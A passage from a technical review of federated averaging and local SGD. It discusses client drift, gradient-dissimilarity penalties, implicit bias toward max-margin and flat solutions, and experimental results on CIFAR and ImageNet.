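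Another of their experiments is more directly relevant to overfitting. They trained with 1, 3, 5 and 7 local epochs on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, using Dirichlet splits with α = 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.01. Final test accuracy was highest with the fewest local epochs. They also recorded each model's training loss when it passed a fixed test accuracy, such as 75.2% on CIFAR-10. Models trained with more local epochs had a lower training loss at that point, so they needed to fit the training data more closely to do equally well on new data. If local epochs regularised the model, their training loss should have been higher.

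### What happens when V is penalised

Dandi and colleagues compared test accuracies after tuning the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and number of local steps for each method. Their main test used a balanced version of EMNIST with 47 classes and 47 clients, of which 10 took part in each round. In the heterogeneous version, each client held all the examples of one class. They also trained on CIFAR-10 with shuffled data and 10 clients, all taking part in every round. The table gives means over at least three runs.

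| Method | EMNIST, one class per client | EMNIST, shuffled | CIFAR-10, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 82.9 ± 0.6 | 88.3 ± 0.1 | 73.1 ± 0.2 |
| FedProx | 83.2 ± 0.2 | 88.2 ± 0.1 | 73.9 ± 0.4 |
| SCAFFOLD | 84.7 ± 0.8 | 88.6 ± 0.1 | 73.9 ± 0.7 |
| FedGA | 86.0 ± 0.6 | 88.7 ± 0.1 | 74.3 ± 0.5 |

The ranking is as expected from the alignment argument, and the gaps are largest where the clients differ most. On shuffled EMNIST, where V is small, the gaps are only a few tenths of a point.

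Higher test accuracy could again come from better optimisation, so Dandi and colleagues also checked training accuracy. On heterogeneous EMNIST, SCAFFOLD and FedGA both had lower training accuracy than FedAvg but higher test accuracy. The correction therefore behaved like a regulariser, while drift was associated with more overfitting. However, FedAvg trained faster in these experiments, so the corrected methods' lower training accuracy may partly reflect slower training, which limits overfitting whether or not gradients are aligned.

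The cleanest test of the penalty is one without drift. With K = 1, FedAvg is ordinary large-batch SGD and the dispersion term is zero, so FedGA's displacement adds only a penalty on V. Dandi and colleagues call this version GradAlign. On shuffled CIFAR-10, it reached noticeably higher test accuracy than large-batch SGD in fewer updates, so penalising disagreement helped even with no drift to correct.

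Two further datasets gave less support. On next-character prediction in Shakespeare's plays, with each of 134 speaking roles as a client, FedGA did no better than FedAvg for any β. The clients' gradients were already nearly equal because all the roles spell their words the same way, so there was almost no V to penalise. On CIFAR-100, with two classes per client, FedGA reached 24.1% and FedAvg 23.6%, a difference smaller than the spread between runs. SCAFFOLD learned nothing there, even with a cap on the size of its gradients.

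FedGA's best settings also fit the formula poorly on the hardest data. SCAFFOLD corresponds to β = η(K−1)/2, which is at least 0.225 for every tested setting with 10 or more local steps. On heterogeneous EMNIST, the best β for FedGA was between 0.025 and 0.05. Unless FedGA's best runs took only one local step per round, it beat SCAFFOLD while cancelling much less of the dispersion term, which the second-order formula cannot explain. On shuffled EMNIST, the best β was between 1.5 and 2.5. In a run with η = 0.2 and K = 10, SCAFFOLD's equivalent would be 0.9, so there FedGA gained from a net penalty on V. For single-class clients, the learning rates of 0.05 to 0.4 were probably too large for a small-step expansion.

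### Does the reward for disagreement favour sharp minima?

Near a good optimum, gradient variance is related to curvature, and Lim and colleagues use this to connect drift with sharpness. Their argument concerns the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of its eigenvalues and measures total curvature across all directions.

Many losses, including the standard one for classification, are the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The Hessian of such a loss has two parts. One is the average of the products of each example's gradient with itself, and the other averages to zero if the labels follow the model's own predicted probabilities. When the model predicts the training labels almost perfectly, the second part is negligible. The trace is then about the mean squared norm of the gradients of individual examples. At an optimum these gradients average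 to zero, so with n examples and ℓ_j as the loss on example j,

trace of H ≈ (1/n) Σ_j ‖∇ℓ_j − ∇f‖²

The variance on the right includes V, the between-client part. Since the dispersion term raises V, Lim and colleagues conclude that this term should lead FedAvg to sharper minima. In their experiments, FedAvg's minima were sharper than SGD's, though the difference was smaller with more local epochs.

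The argument has two weak steps. First, raising V raises the total variance only if the variance within clients does not fall by as much, and even then the link between variance and curvature holds only for losses of this type. In the two-client example, V rises from 0.64 to 0.71 while the curvature of the global loss is 2.5 everywhere. Second, the approximation requires a nearly perfect fit, at which each example's gradient is close to zero, and so are V and its slope. The reward for disagreement is therefore weakest where the approximation holds.

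### Many local steps

The second-order formula drops terms of order η³K³. To see what these do when clients train for many local epochs, Lim and colleagues kept the largest of them. Let d_i = ∇f_i − ∇f be client i's departure from the global gradient. Their modified loss is then approximately

f − (ηK/4) × mean of ‖d_i‖² at x − (ηK/3)∇f_i(x) + (η²K²/6) × mean of d_i·Hd_i

The middle term now rewards disagreement at points that the clients reach about a third of the way through the round, instead of at x. The last term, which Lim and colleagues call the secondary dispersion term, penalises disagreement in directions where the loss curves upwards. This penalty grows with K² and the reward only with K, so more local epochs should reduce the gradient dissimilarity. Lim and colleagues stress that this need not help, because any term that moves the path away from that of f is a bias, whether it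 raises or lowers V.

Lim and colleagues looked for these effects on CIFAR-10, using a residual network (one with shortcut connections between layers) and 100 clients. The split was more extreme, with α = 0.05, and clients trained for three local epochs per round at a learning rate of 0.001. FedAvg without the dispersion term now had lower gradient dissimilarity than SGD but converged more slowly. SCAFFOLD did much better than this version of FedAvg and came close to SGD. Lim and colleagues infer that FedAvg is held back mainly by bias and not by the extra noise of diverse gradients, since it did worse than SGD even with less diverse gradients. They attribute the remaining gap between SCAFFOLD and SGD to control variates that are out of date by the middle of a round, which causes an error that grows with η, K and the curvature.

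The two-client example suggests why low dissimilarity came with poor results. With η = 0.1 and K = 10, FedAvg settles at 0.604. If each round also subtracts the second-order term, as Lim and colleagues did, the model settles at 1.025, past the optimum. V is 0.21 there, compared with 0.64 at the optimum, but the global loss is 0.263, higher than FedAvg's 0.248. The higher-order terms had already cancelled part of the reward, so subtracting the whole second-order term overcorrected. It is uncertain whether the same thing happened on CIFAR-10. If the images were spread evenly, each client took only about six steps per round, and with ηK near 0.006 the higher-order terms would matter only if some curvatures were in the hundreds.

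The example also shows that the secondary term reduces the reward without reversing it. In the formula, the penalty exceeds the reward in a direction of curvature λ once ηKλ passes 1.5, which would happen at K = 6 for the two clients, whose mean curvature is 2.5. But V at FedAvg's fixed point keeps rising with K, to 1.20 at K = 10 and towards 1.56 after that. By the point where the penalty exceeds the reward in the formula, the terms it omits are as large as the ones it includes.

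### How far the expansion can be trusted

The modified loss is accurate only if ηK times the largest curvature is small. The table compares the minimum of the second-order modified loss with FedAvg's fixed point for the two clients, again with η = 0.1.

| Local steps K | Minimum of the modified loss | FedAvg settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.778 | 0.771 |
| 5 | 0.698 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.604 |
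| 20 | −0.889 | 0.532 |
| 50 | no minimum | 0.501 |

From K = 26, the reward for V outweighs the curvature of f and the modified loss falls without limit, while the real algorithm settles near 0.5. The modified loss gives the correct sign of the effect for every K, but the size it gives is meaningless after about 10 steps. For quadratic losses, we can use the exact fixed point instead. *Faster to the Wrong Answer* (Wang, 2026) proves how far this point can lie from the optimum for any stable learning rate. In this example, the distance approaches that worst case of 0.3 as K grows.

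Smith and colleagues made the same assumption in their own analysis and called it extreme, because an epoch of SGD usually contains many batches. Lim and colleagues reply that proofs about federated learning commonly require η to be below 1/(KL) anyway. That is a fair comparison between theories, but practitioners take many local steps because they want each round to move the model a long way. The condition is stricter when only some clients take part in each round, because ηK must then be small compared with one over the number of rounds needed to go through all the clients.

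*On a continuous time model of gradient descent dynamics and instability* explains that backward error analysis constructs the modified flow to approximate one gradient step, but that the same flow can also be used over several steps.

With one correction, the flow in that 2023 paper has an error of order η³ per step, and these errors can add up. The corresponding error for a federated round is of order η³K³. Over a fixed amount of training, roughly 1/(ηK) rounds, the accumulated error stays smaller than the effect of the dispersion term, but the expansion does not guarantee this over much longer runs.

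The calculation also follows the average path over all batch orders and ignores the scatter of individual runs around it. Lim and colleagues say their results describe the short-term behaviour of FedAvg on heterogeneous data. They contrast this with Gu and colleagues' analysis of local SGD, which covers the long period after the model reaches a low training loss, when noise slowly moves it among solutions that fit equally well.

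## Which solution does drift select when many models fit all the data?

Under interpolation, a client that starts a round from a model fitting all clients' data has zero gradient, so its local steps leave the model unchanged. Federated averaging therefore need not have the biased fixed points that arise when clients have no common solution. But a model with more parameters than training examples usually has many common solutions, and drift could still lead training to a different one than central training finds.

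### Linear regression

Zhu, Vardhan and Mazumdar (2024), in *Effectiveness of Distributed Gradient Descent with Local Steps for Overparameterized Models*, start with linear regression, where a model x predicts the label of an input u as the inner product u·x. They let each client train until its own loss is zero. When a client has fewer examples than the model has parameters, many models fit its data perfectly, and gradient descent finds the one nearest to its starting point. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) explains why. The gradient on any example is a multiple of that example's input, so training can only change the model by a linear combination of the inputs, whatever the step size or batch size.

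Local training therefore projects the shared model onto the client's set of perfect fits, and the server averages the projections. Let x_c be the perfect fit to all the data with the smallest norm, which is where central gradient descent ends if it starts from zero. Let P_i be the matrix that projects onto the span of client i's inputs. The client returns a model y_i with

y_i − x_c = (I − P_i)(x − x_c)

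so it removes the part of the error that its own inputs can detect. If P̄ is the mean of the P_i, a round multiplies the error by I − P̄. Starting from zero, the distance to x_c after t rounds is at most (1 − θ)^t ‖x_c‖, where θ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of P̄.

For example, suppose client 1 holds the input (1, 0, 0) with label 1, and client 2 holds (1, 1, 0) with label 2. Any model whose first parameter is 1 fits client 1's data, and any model whose first two parameters add up to 2 fits client 2's. Starting from zero, client 1 moves to (1, 0, 0) and client 2 to (1, 1, 0), which average to (1, 0.5, 0). The next average is (1.125, 0.625, 0), and the model converges to (1, 1, 0). The smallest nonzero eigenvalue of P̄ is 0.146, so in the long run each round multiplies the error by about 0.854. *FedExP* (2023) speeds up this kind of process by moving the server's model beyond the average.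 Doubling the server's update here would lower the factor to 0.707.

Neither input involves the third parameter, so every model (1, 1, c) fits the data perfectly. FedAvg leaves c at its starting value, which is 0 here. If it started from (0, 0, 5), it would end at (1, 1, 5).

The result doesn't depend on long local training. Only one perfect fit lies in the span of all the clients' inputs, because the difference between two such fits would be in the span and also orthogonal to every input, so it would be zero. FedAvg with any K, SCAFFOLD and central gradient descent all stay in that span if they start from zero, because each gradient is a combination of inputs and SCAFFOLD's control variates are combinations of gradients. Any of these methods that reaches a perfect fit therefore reaches the same one. In linear regression where some model fits every client's data, drift doesn't affect which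 solution they reach, and correcting it can change only how fast they get there.

With more examples per client than parameters, each client has a unique optimum and FedAvg's bias generally returns. Zhu and colleagues ran experiments between these extremes, with 10 clients, 50 examples each and a true model drawn independently for each client. The gap between FedAvg and central training peaked at around 500 parameters, the total number of examples, and vanished only for much larger models, where the two also had the same error on new data.

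### Classification and the maximum margin

In classification, suppose the labels are +1 and −1 and some linear model x puts every client's examples on the correct side. The logistic loss then keeps falling as the parameters grow but never reaches zero, so the solution is a direction instead of a point, and only the direction of x affects the predicted class. The maximum-margin solution x̂ is the smallest x for which label × (u·x) is at least 1 on every example u, and its boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest example. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that central gradient descent converges to the direction of x̂.

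Zhu and colleagues prove the same for FedAvg. They assume that the pooled data are separable in this way and that the loss is smooth and falls exponentially for well-classified examples, as the logistic loss does. The learning rate η must be at most of order 1/K. After t rounds the model is then

x_t = log(Kt) x̂ + a remainder that stays bounded

so the error in its direction is of order 1/log(Kt). The theorem holds for any number of local steps, and also for random batches if each client goes through its whole dataset in every pass.

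This convergence is slow. After 60 rounds of 60 steps, log(Kt) is about 8, and halving the bound on the error would take 13 million steps in total. Central gradient descent is equally slow, so although the two methods converge to the same limit, they may still differ throughout any practical training run.

Zhu and colleagues also conclude that local steps speed up training, but their theorem doesn't support this. Their bound on the loss is of order 1/(Kt) only if η is treated as a constant, and the theorem makes η shrink like 1/K. For logistic regression the loss eventually falls like 1/(ηKt), so with that η extra local steps don't speed up training. A speedup requires a larger η. *Local Steps Speed Up Local GD for Heterogeneous Distributed Logistic Regression* (2025) proves a rate of 1/(KR) over R rounds by using learning rates far above 1/K.

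Crawshaw, Woodworth and Liu (2025), in *Constant Stepsize Local GD for Logistic Regression*, prove that the loss converges for any η and any K, after an initial phase when it may rise between rounds. On 1,000 MNIST images split over five clients, a larger η or K gave a lower final loss despite the instability. But they state that nobody knows which direction the model converges to when η or K is large. The known result on direction covers the case where clients move little per round, which keeps FedAvg close to gradient descent.

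### A case where drift changes the solution

For learning rates that do not shrink with K, Zhu and colleagues analyse a variant in which each client exactly minimises an exponential loss plus a tiny penalty (λ/2)‖x − x_t‖². As λ goes to 0, the model's direction after a fixed number of rounds approaches that of another averaged-projection method, in which each client projects onto the set of models that give all its examples a margin of at least 1. The averages converge to a model that meets every client's margin requirement, but not necessarily to the one with the smallest norm.

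The regression example shows how they can differ. Let client 1 hold the input (1, 0, 0) and client 2 hold (0.5, 0.5, 0), both with label +1. A model now fits client 1's data if its first parameter is at least 1, and client 2's data if its first two parameters add up to at least 2. The only change from regression is that a model can overshoot a client's target and still fit its data.

| After round | Regression | Classification |
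|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5, 0) | (1, 0.5, 0) |
| 2 | (1.125, 0.625, 0) | (1.125, 0.625, 0) |
| 3 | (1.125, 0.688, 0) | (1.188, 0.688, 0) |
| 4 | (1.109, 0.734, 0) | (1.219, 0.719, 0) |
| Limit | (1, 1, 0) | (1.25, 0.75, 0) |

In regression, client 1's updates keep pulling the first parameter back to 1, but in classification they don't, so the overshoot from the early rounds remains. The maximum-margin direction is (1, 1, 0), with a margin of 0.707. Drift leads FedAvg to a different direction with a margin of 0.686, which is slightly worse by the usual criterion.

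Zhu and colleagues also give a remedy, which is to start training at zero and have the server multiply the average in round t by t/(t + 1). The projections then converge to the maximum-margin solution. The factor shrinks the model a little each round, like a weight decay that fades, so it gradually removes the early overshoot.

In the experiments, plain FedAvg did not need the modification. With 10 clients, 500 examples and 1,500 parameters, its direction approached that of the central model for every K tested, and the modified version was slightly slower. The modified version ran for 120 rounds with λ = 0.0001. Its guarantee requires far fewer rounds than ln(1/λ)/ln ln(1/λ), which is about 4 here, so it does not cover these runs.

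They also used CIFAR-10 to train only the last linear layer of ResNet50, an image network pretrained on ImageNet. For each of the 10 clients, half the images came from one class. After 60 rounds of 60 local steps, the layer was close in direction to one trained centrally for 3,600 steps, and test accuracy was very similar. This is useful evidence about fine-tuning, but the layer has about 20,000 weights for 50,000 images, so a perfect fit is not guaranteed. The rest of the network was frozen, so the test can't show whether drift changes the features a network learns.

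### Learned features bring the bias back

When a network learns its features, a client has many local solutions that fit its data equally well. Ma and Obuchi (2026), in *Understanding Head Geometry and Dynamics in Federated Regression*, study clients that keep their feature layers private and share only the last linear layer, the head. To make the problem solvable, they treat the features of the training examples as free variables and penalise large features and heads. A client's optimum then fixes the lengths of the head's rows and the angles between them, but any rotation of the head in feature space is equally good.

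When each client returns the optimal head nearest to the one it received, which a very weak FedProx penalty achieves, the average doesn't in general reach the central solution. Ma and Obuchi prove this, although Zhu and colleagues' regression result might suggest otherwise. Ma and Obuchi's theorem is for two or more outputs, but the formulas are simplest with one, where the head is a single vector. With both penalties set to 0.1, the squared length of client i's best head is √s_i − 0.1, where s_i is the variance of its labels. For two equally large clients with the same mean label and variances 1 and 4, the squared lengths are 0.9 and 1.9. Averaging the aligned vectors gives a squared length of 1.354, while training on the pooled data would give 1.481.

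FedAvg's head is never larger than the central one in any direction, and the two match only if all clients' labels have the same means and covariances. The penalties cause this gap by making each client prefer a head of a particular size. No head is then optimal for every client, so interpolation no longer offers the protection it did. Most practitioners train with weight decay, which can have the same effect.

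Ma and Obuchi checked the prediction with deep networks on ten regression datasets, training for 4,000 local epochs in each of eight rounds. The final heads typically differed from the predicted limit by about 0.03% with the weak penalty and 1.6% without it. When clients exchanged their label means and covariances once and corrected their losses, the heads moved to the central solution and the median test error on the image datasets fell slightly, so the smaller heads did not appear to provide useful regularisation on those datasets.

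### Drift can reveal shared features

The strongest theoretical case for drift concerns clients that need different models built on the same features. In *FedAvg with Fine Tuning* (Collins, Hassani and colleagues, 2022), client i's label for input u is u·(B*w_i*) plus noise. The k columns of B* are the features that all clients share, and k is far smaller than the number of input dimensions. The vector w_i* is the client's own head. FedAvg trains a single B and a single w, which each client then fine-tunes on its own data. No single model fits every client, so the aim of the shared training is to find the right features.

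With unlimited data, client i's loss is ‖Bw − B*w_i*‖²/2. Averaged over clients, this is ‖Bw − B*w̄*‖²/2 plus a constant, where w̄* is the mean of the true heads. The global loss therefore depends on the true features only through the single combination B*w̄*, and any B and w with Bw = B*w̄* minimise it. Minimising the global loss does not require learning the other k − 1 directions.

Local steps supply the missing information in two stages:

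1. In the first step, each client moves the shared head w towards its own. If B is suitably scaled, the result is close to ηBᵀB*w_i*.
2. In the second step, the gradient for B depends on this new head, so the update contains a product of B*w_i* with the client's own head. Averaged over clients whose true heads point in enough different directions, these products cover all k features.

Collins and colleagues prove that FedAvg with two or more local steps finds the space of shared features exponentially fast, provided that the step size η is small enough and the starting point is reasonable. With one local step it can fail, because for any full-rank starting feature matrix B there is a true matrix B* for which the distance from the right feature space never falls below 70% of its initial value. In simulations with 100 inputs, five features and 40 clients, one-step training converged to a stationary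 point of the global loss and multi-step FedAvg did not, yet multi-step FedAvg had the lower error on a new client after fine-tuning.

Here the benefit comes from the drift itself, and heterogeneity helps because clients with identical heads would cover only one direction. If SCAFFOLD's control variates were exact, they would remove this benefit, because all clients would take the same first step and their heads would not separate. Differences between clients would enter the average only through smaller, higher-order terms. Collins and colleagues did not test SCAFFOLD, so how much of the benefit it loses in practice is an open question.

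A convolutional network trained on 80 classes of CIFAR-100 with 50 local steps per round adapted better to CIFAR-10, and to clients with the other 20 CIFAR-100 classes, than one trained with a single step per round. Both took the same total number of local steps, so the one-step network had 50 times as many rounds. However, one-step training averages gradients over clients at every step and so in effect uses larger batches, which can hurt generalisation even without heterogeneity. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, one-step training produced dissimilar features even for images of the same class, which could mean that the network was poorly trained. The experiments fit the theory, but they do not isolate the effect of drift, and they measure accuracy after fine-tuning, which is weak evidence about the shared model's own accuracy.

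### Heterogeneity and invariant features

Some features predict the label in the same way for every client, while others help on one client's data and mislead on another's. *The Implicit Bias of Heterogeneity towards Invariance* (Xu, Gu and Fang, 2024) shows that SGD can learn the first kind without the second if each batch comes from a single source of data. In the paper's model, the label depends on a matrix A* that is the same everywhere, plus a spurious matrix that varies between sources and does not average to zero. SGD with a large learning rate on one source at a time recovers A* alone, whereas SGD on pooled batches also learns the average spurious part.

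While the spurious part of the model is small, a step of size η on a source with spurious strength s multiplies it by about 1 + ηs. Suppose s is 10 for half the sources and −8 for the rest, with a mean of 1, and η = 0.05. Pooled batches multiply the spurious part by 1.05 at every step, so it grows. Alternating between the two kinds of source multiplies it by 1.5 and then 0.6, or 0.9 over two steps, so it shrinks. With η = 0.01 the product is 1.1 × 0.92 = 1.012, and the spurious part grows again. It shrinks only when the steps are large and the sources differ strongly, and simulations by Xu and colleagues show both thresholds.

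Xu and colleagues suggest that the result offers insight into federated learning, but their algorithm trains one model in sequence and never averages. Averaging reverses the effect. If clients of both kinds take two local steps and the server averages all their models, the spurious part is multiplied by (1.5² + 0.6²)/2 = 1.305 per round, compared with 1.05² = 1.1025 for two central steps. The excess is exactly what the dispersion term predicts. Drift therefore makes FedAvg learn the spurious feature faster than pooled training does here, and SCAFFOLD with exact control variates would only bring it back to the pooled rate. The spurious part would still shrink if the server sampled a single client per round, since the rounds would then alternate between sources.

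The guarantee also requires that the invariant and spurious parts be nearly orthogonal, that the initial parameter values be very small, and that training stop after a limited number of steps. Xu and colleagues extend it to two-layer networks with quadratic activations, and all their experiments use simulated data.

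## Why can local steps improve generalisation when clients share the same data?

When all clients draw from one training set, as in local SGD in a data centre, gradient dissimilarity is zero at every model and the dispersion term vanishes. The local models still move apart during a round because each client computes its gradients on different random batches. The strongest evidence that local steps improve accuracy on new data, and the most detailed explanation of why they do, come from this setting.

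### Post-local SGD and the dispute over it

Adding processors to a training run usually enlarges the total batch, and networks trained on very large batches often do worse on new data. Lin, Patel and colleagues (2018), in *Don't Use Large Mini-Batches, Use Local SGD*, trained ResNet-20, a small residual network, on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients and 128 images per client at each step. Ordinary SGD on the combined batch of 2,048 was less accurate on the test images than a single client with a batch of 128. Both fitted the training images perfectly, so poor optimisation could not explain the gap.

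With four local steps per round from the beginning, training accuracy reached only 95%. Lin and colleagues therefore proposed post-local SGD, which averages gradients at every step for the first part of training and then switches to local steps. They switched when the learning rate first dropped, halfway through training. The table gives mean test accuracy over three runs, in per cent.

| Network and dataset | SGD, batch 256 | SGD, batch 2,048 | Post-local SGD, K = 16 | Post-local SGD, K = 32 |
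|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 92.63 | 92.48 | 92.80 | 93.02 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 68.84 | 68.17 | 69.24 | 69.38 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 79.78 | 79.31 | 80.28 | 80.65 |

With the same total batch as the large-batch runs, post-local SGD matched or beat the small-batch runs. Lin and colleagues also checked that the gain did not come simply from updating the shared model less often. When they raised SGD's batch from 2,048 to 16,384 at the switching point, ResNet-20 reached 92.0% on CIFAR-10. Post-local SGD with eight local steps, which computes the same number of gradients between communications, reached 92.9%.

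They suggested that noise was the cause. During the local phase, each client computes gradients from 128 images instead of 2,048, so the noise in its steps has 16 times the variance. The Hessian of the post-local model also had smaller eigenvalues than that of the large-batch model, so it had reached a flatter minimum. The gain was smaller on ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Post-local SGD reached 76.18% accuracy, against 75.87% for SGD with a total batch of 4,096. With a batch of 8,192, the two were within 0.01 points of each other.

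*Trade-offs of Local SGD at Scale* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Frankle and colleagues, 2021) tested the idea on ImageNet, using more than 47,000 GPU hours, and found that local steps mostly reduced accuracy. The team trained larger residual networks for 90 epochs and switched to local steps at epoch 30, when the learning rate first dropped. Training and validation accuracy both fell as they added clients or local steps, and the size of the drop depended mainly on the product NK. SGD with the same number of clients did not lose accuracy. The fall in training accuracy suggests that local steps hampered optimisation and that any regularising effect was too weak to make up for it.

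Switching to local steps later in training helped, apparently because their benefit was temporary. Immediately after a switch, the training error was higher than SGD's and the validation error was lower, as one would expect from a regulariser, but a model that spent longer on local steps usually finished with lower accuracy. Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues therefore concluded that the switch should come as late as possible. They did find gains on TinyImageNet, a smaller, low-resolution version of ImageNet, and so suspected that the effect depends on the scale of the task.

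Their choice of learning rate may also have put local steps at a disadvantage, because they raised it in proportion to the total batch size, a common rule for SGD. *On the Choice of Learning Rate for Local SGD* shows that local steps bias the gradient estimate by an amount that depends on the learning rate, so the rule harms local SGD.

### When the gain appears

Gu and colleagues tried to settle the dispute with a simpler experiment. They removed momentum, kept the learning rate constant, and trained SGD and local SGD from the same starting point for the same number of epochs. Local SGD generalised better only when the learning rate was small, training was long, and K was tuned to the learning rate.

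Local steps also improved test accuracy when training started from random parameters with a learning rate of 0.32, but they reduced it at 3.2, where the early phase of training went badly. Even from a trained model, the gain disappeared at a learning rate of 1.6. Local SGD did worse than SGD during the first few epochs, but its later advantage grew with longer training.

Gu and colleagues then gave SGD the learning rate that suited it best and added local steps without changing anything else. Starting from trained checkpoints, the best results were:

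| Dataset and network | Learning rate η | Local steps K | Gain in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 0.5 | 750 | 1.1 points |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.064 | 26 | 0.3 points |

The best K for CIFAR-10, 750 steps, is large. With a total batch of 4,096, an epoch has about 12 steps, so the clients averaged their models about every 60 epochs, or only about four times in the 250-epoch run. On ImageNet, 26 steps are about a sixth of an epoch, and the clients averaged about 300 times.

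These conditions explain much of the disagreement. With a fixed training budget and a decaying learning rate, switching to local SGD too early means running it at too large a learning rate, while switching too late leaves little time for the benefit to build up, so the best time to switch depends on the dataset and the schedule. In Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues' experiments, the gain usually vanished right after the next drop in the learning rate, but they had kept K constant. Gu and colleagues reproduced this result and found that the gain remained if they raised K after the drop. In their follow-up, *A Quadratic Synchronization Rule for Distributed Deep Learning* (2023), they set K proportional to 1/η², which lengthens the rounds as the learning rate η decays.

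Slow optimisation alone does not explain the gain. Local SGD usually reduces the training loss more slowly than SGD, which could limit overfitting as early stopping does. But Gu and colleagues point out that SGD with early stopping may have a higher training loss than post-local SGD and still generalises worse.

### How noise moves a model along a valley

A loss with two parameters shows the mechanism. Let

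f(u, v) = h(v)u²/2

where h(v) is positive. Every point with u = 0 is a minimum, so the minima form the floor of a valley that runs along v. The curvature across the valley is h(v), which makes some parts of the floor flat and others sharp. The gradient along the valley is h′(v)u²/2, where h′ is the slope of h. It is zero on the floor, so exact gradient descent stops when it gets there, however sharp the place is.

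Random batches keep the model moving. Suppose that the gradient in u has noise of variance σ² for a single example, and so σ²/B for a batch of B. SGD then makes u fluctuate around 0 with variance of about ησ²/(2hB). The average of u² is positive, so the gradient along the valley no longer averages to zero. Each step moves v by an average of

−η²h′σ²/(4hB)

The minus sign means that v moves towards lower curvature. Noise also displaced SCAFFOLD's long-run average towards the flatter side of a single minimum, but the slope of the loss limited that displacement. Along a valley floor, the loss has no slope to limit the movement, so small movements add up.

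The movements along the floor add up slowly because each is proportional to η². With η = 0.01 and a curvature of about 1, the model reaches the floor in a few hundred steps, but moving a substantial distance along it takes on the order of 1/η² = 10,000 steps.

Now let N clients share the work, each with a batch of B/N. The noise in each client's steps has N times the variance that it has under SGD, so the clients spread out across the valley during a round. After k local steps, a client's mean squared distance from the average of all the clients is

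(N − 1) × (ησ²/(2hB)) × (1 − e^(−2ηhk))

When the server averages the models, these distances cancel, and the shared model fluctuates across the valley no more than it would under SGD. But each client has already moved along the valley in response to its own u. The gradient along the valley depends on u², so clients on opposite sides of the floor move the same way, and averaging does not cancel this movement. Over a whole round, the push towards lower curvature is larger than SGD's by the factor

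1 + (N − 1)ψ(2ηKh), where ψ(x) = (e^(−x) − 1 + x)/x

The function ψ rises from 0 to 1 as x grows. The table gives the factor for 16 clients, with η = 0.01 and h = 1.

| Local steps K | ψ(2ηKh) | Push compared with SGD |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 2.4 times |
| 50 | 0.37 | 6.5 times |
| 100 | 0.57 | 9.5 times |
| 500 | 0.90 | 14.5 times |
| no limit | 1 | 16 times |

Gradient noise in v also moves the model randomly along the valley. Each client's random movement has N times the variance of SGD's, but these movements are independent across clients, so averaging divides the variance by N, back to SGD's level. Local steps therefore make the push up to N times stronger and leave the random movement unchanged.

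A larger learning rate does not have the same effect. Multiplying η by √N makes SGD's push per step N times stronger, but also makes the variance of the wandering N times larger. In one of Gu and colleagues' experiments, SGD with a larger learning rate still had a test accuracy about 2 points lower than local SGD.

### The slow SDE

Gu and colleagues prove this for general losses. They show that over about 1/η steps, local SGD stays within a distance of order √η of SGD (ignoring a logarithm), even when a round lasts for a large part of that period. The standard SDE for SGD therefore cannot distinguish the two methods over that period. So they follow training for about 1/η² steps, using an equation they call the slow SDE because one step takes η² units of time instead of η.

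The analysis assumes that the minima form a smooth surface, called a manifold, and that the loss curves upwards in every direction that leaves it. Training first descends to the manifold, in roughly 1/η steps. Let ζ be the model's position on it after that. The slow SDE for local SGD is

dζ = P[ (1/√B) Σ_∥^(1/2) dW − (1/(2B)) ∇³f[Σ̂] dt − ((N − 1)/(2B)) ∇³f[Ψ̂] dt ]

The operator P keeps the position on the manifold. The diffusion (the dW term) is the random wandering from the gradient noise along the manifold, Σ_∥. The SDE drift (the two dt terms) comes from the rest of the noise:

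- Σ̂ is the remaining noise covariance, written in the directions of the Hessian's eigenvectors, with the entry for directions i and j divided by the sum of their curvatures, λ_i + λ_j.
- Ψ̂ is Σ̂ with each entry multiplied by ψ(ηK(λ_i + λ_j)).
- ∇³f[M] is the gradient of the Hessian's entries weighted by those of M, with M held fixed. Moving against it lowers the curvature, mainly in the directions where M is large.

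SGD also has the Σ̂ term, and local steps add the Ψ̂ term. When ηK is small, Ψ̂ is close to zero and local SGD behaves like SGD. When ηK is large, Ψ̂ approaches Σ̂ and the SDE drift becomes N times stronger. In the valley example, only one direction has curvature, so λ_i + λ_j is 2h and the equation gives the factor in the table.

The theorem takes K proportional to 1/η and bounds the error of the approximation by order η^(1/4) over about 1/η² steps. It therefore fits the experimental conditions, because a small learning rate makes the equation accurate, long training gives the SDE drift time to act, and K has to be large enough for ψ to matter. The typical distance between the model and the manifold grows like η√K, so if K is too large, the clients move too far from the manifold for the equation to describe them. Gu and colleagues accordingly found that test accuracy rose with K and then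 fell, except at the smallest learning rates on CIFAR-10, where it was still rising at the largest K they tried.

Weight decay and normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal signals, break the assumptions by changing the shape of the minima, though Gu and colleagues expect local steps to strengthen the SDE drift in these cases too. The gradient noise must also persist on the manifold. If every training example has a zero gradient at a minimum, batch gradients have no noise there and the model stays still. Randomly changing the labels or images prevents this.

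### Does lower curvature improve accuracy?

The theory shows that local steps move the model towards lower curvature faster. Gu and colleagues hypothesise that this improves test accuracy. They expect the hypothesis to hold for common networks on standard benchmarks, but not for every problem, and they name the lack of a proof as the main limitation of their work.

They offer some evidence for it. If flatter minima generalise better, reducing the random wandering should help, because the model will follow the SDE drift more closely. To test this, they added clients while keeping η, K and each client's batch size fixed, which shrinks the diffusion and, when ηK is large, leaves the SDE drift almost unchanged. Test accuracy rose with the number of clients on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But the runs had equal numbers of steps, so those with more clients processed more data, which may explain part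 of the improvement.

The clearest special case is training with label noise, in which a random fraction of the labels is wrong at each step. The diffusion term of the slow SDE then vanishes, leaving a smooth descent on the trace of the Hessian. Earlier work had found that a smaller trace is associated with better generalisation in residual networks and with simpler solutions in small linear networks.

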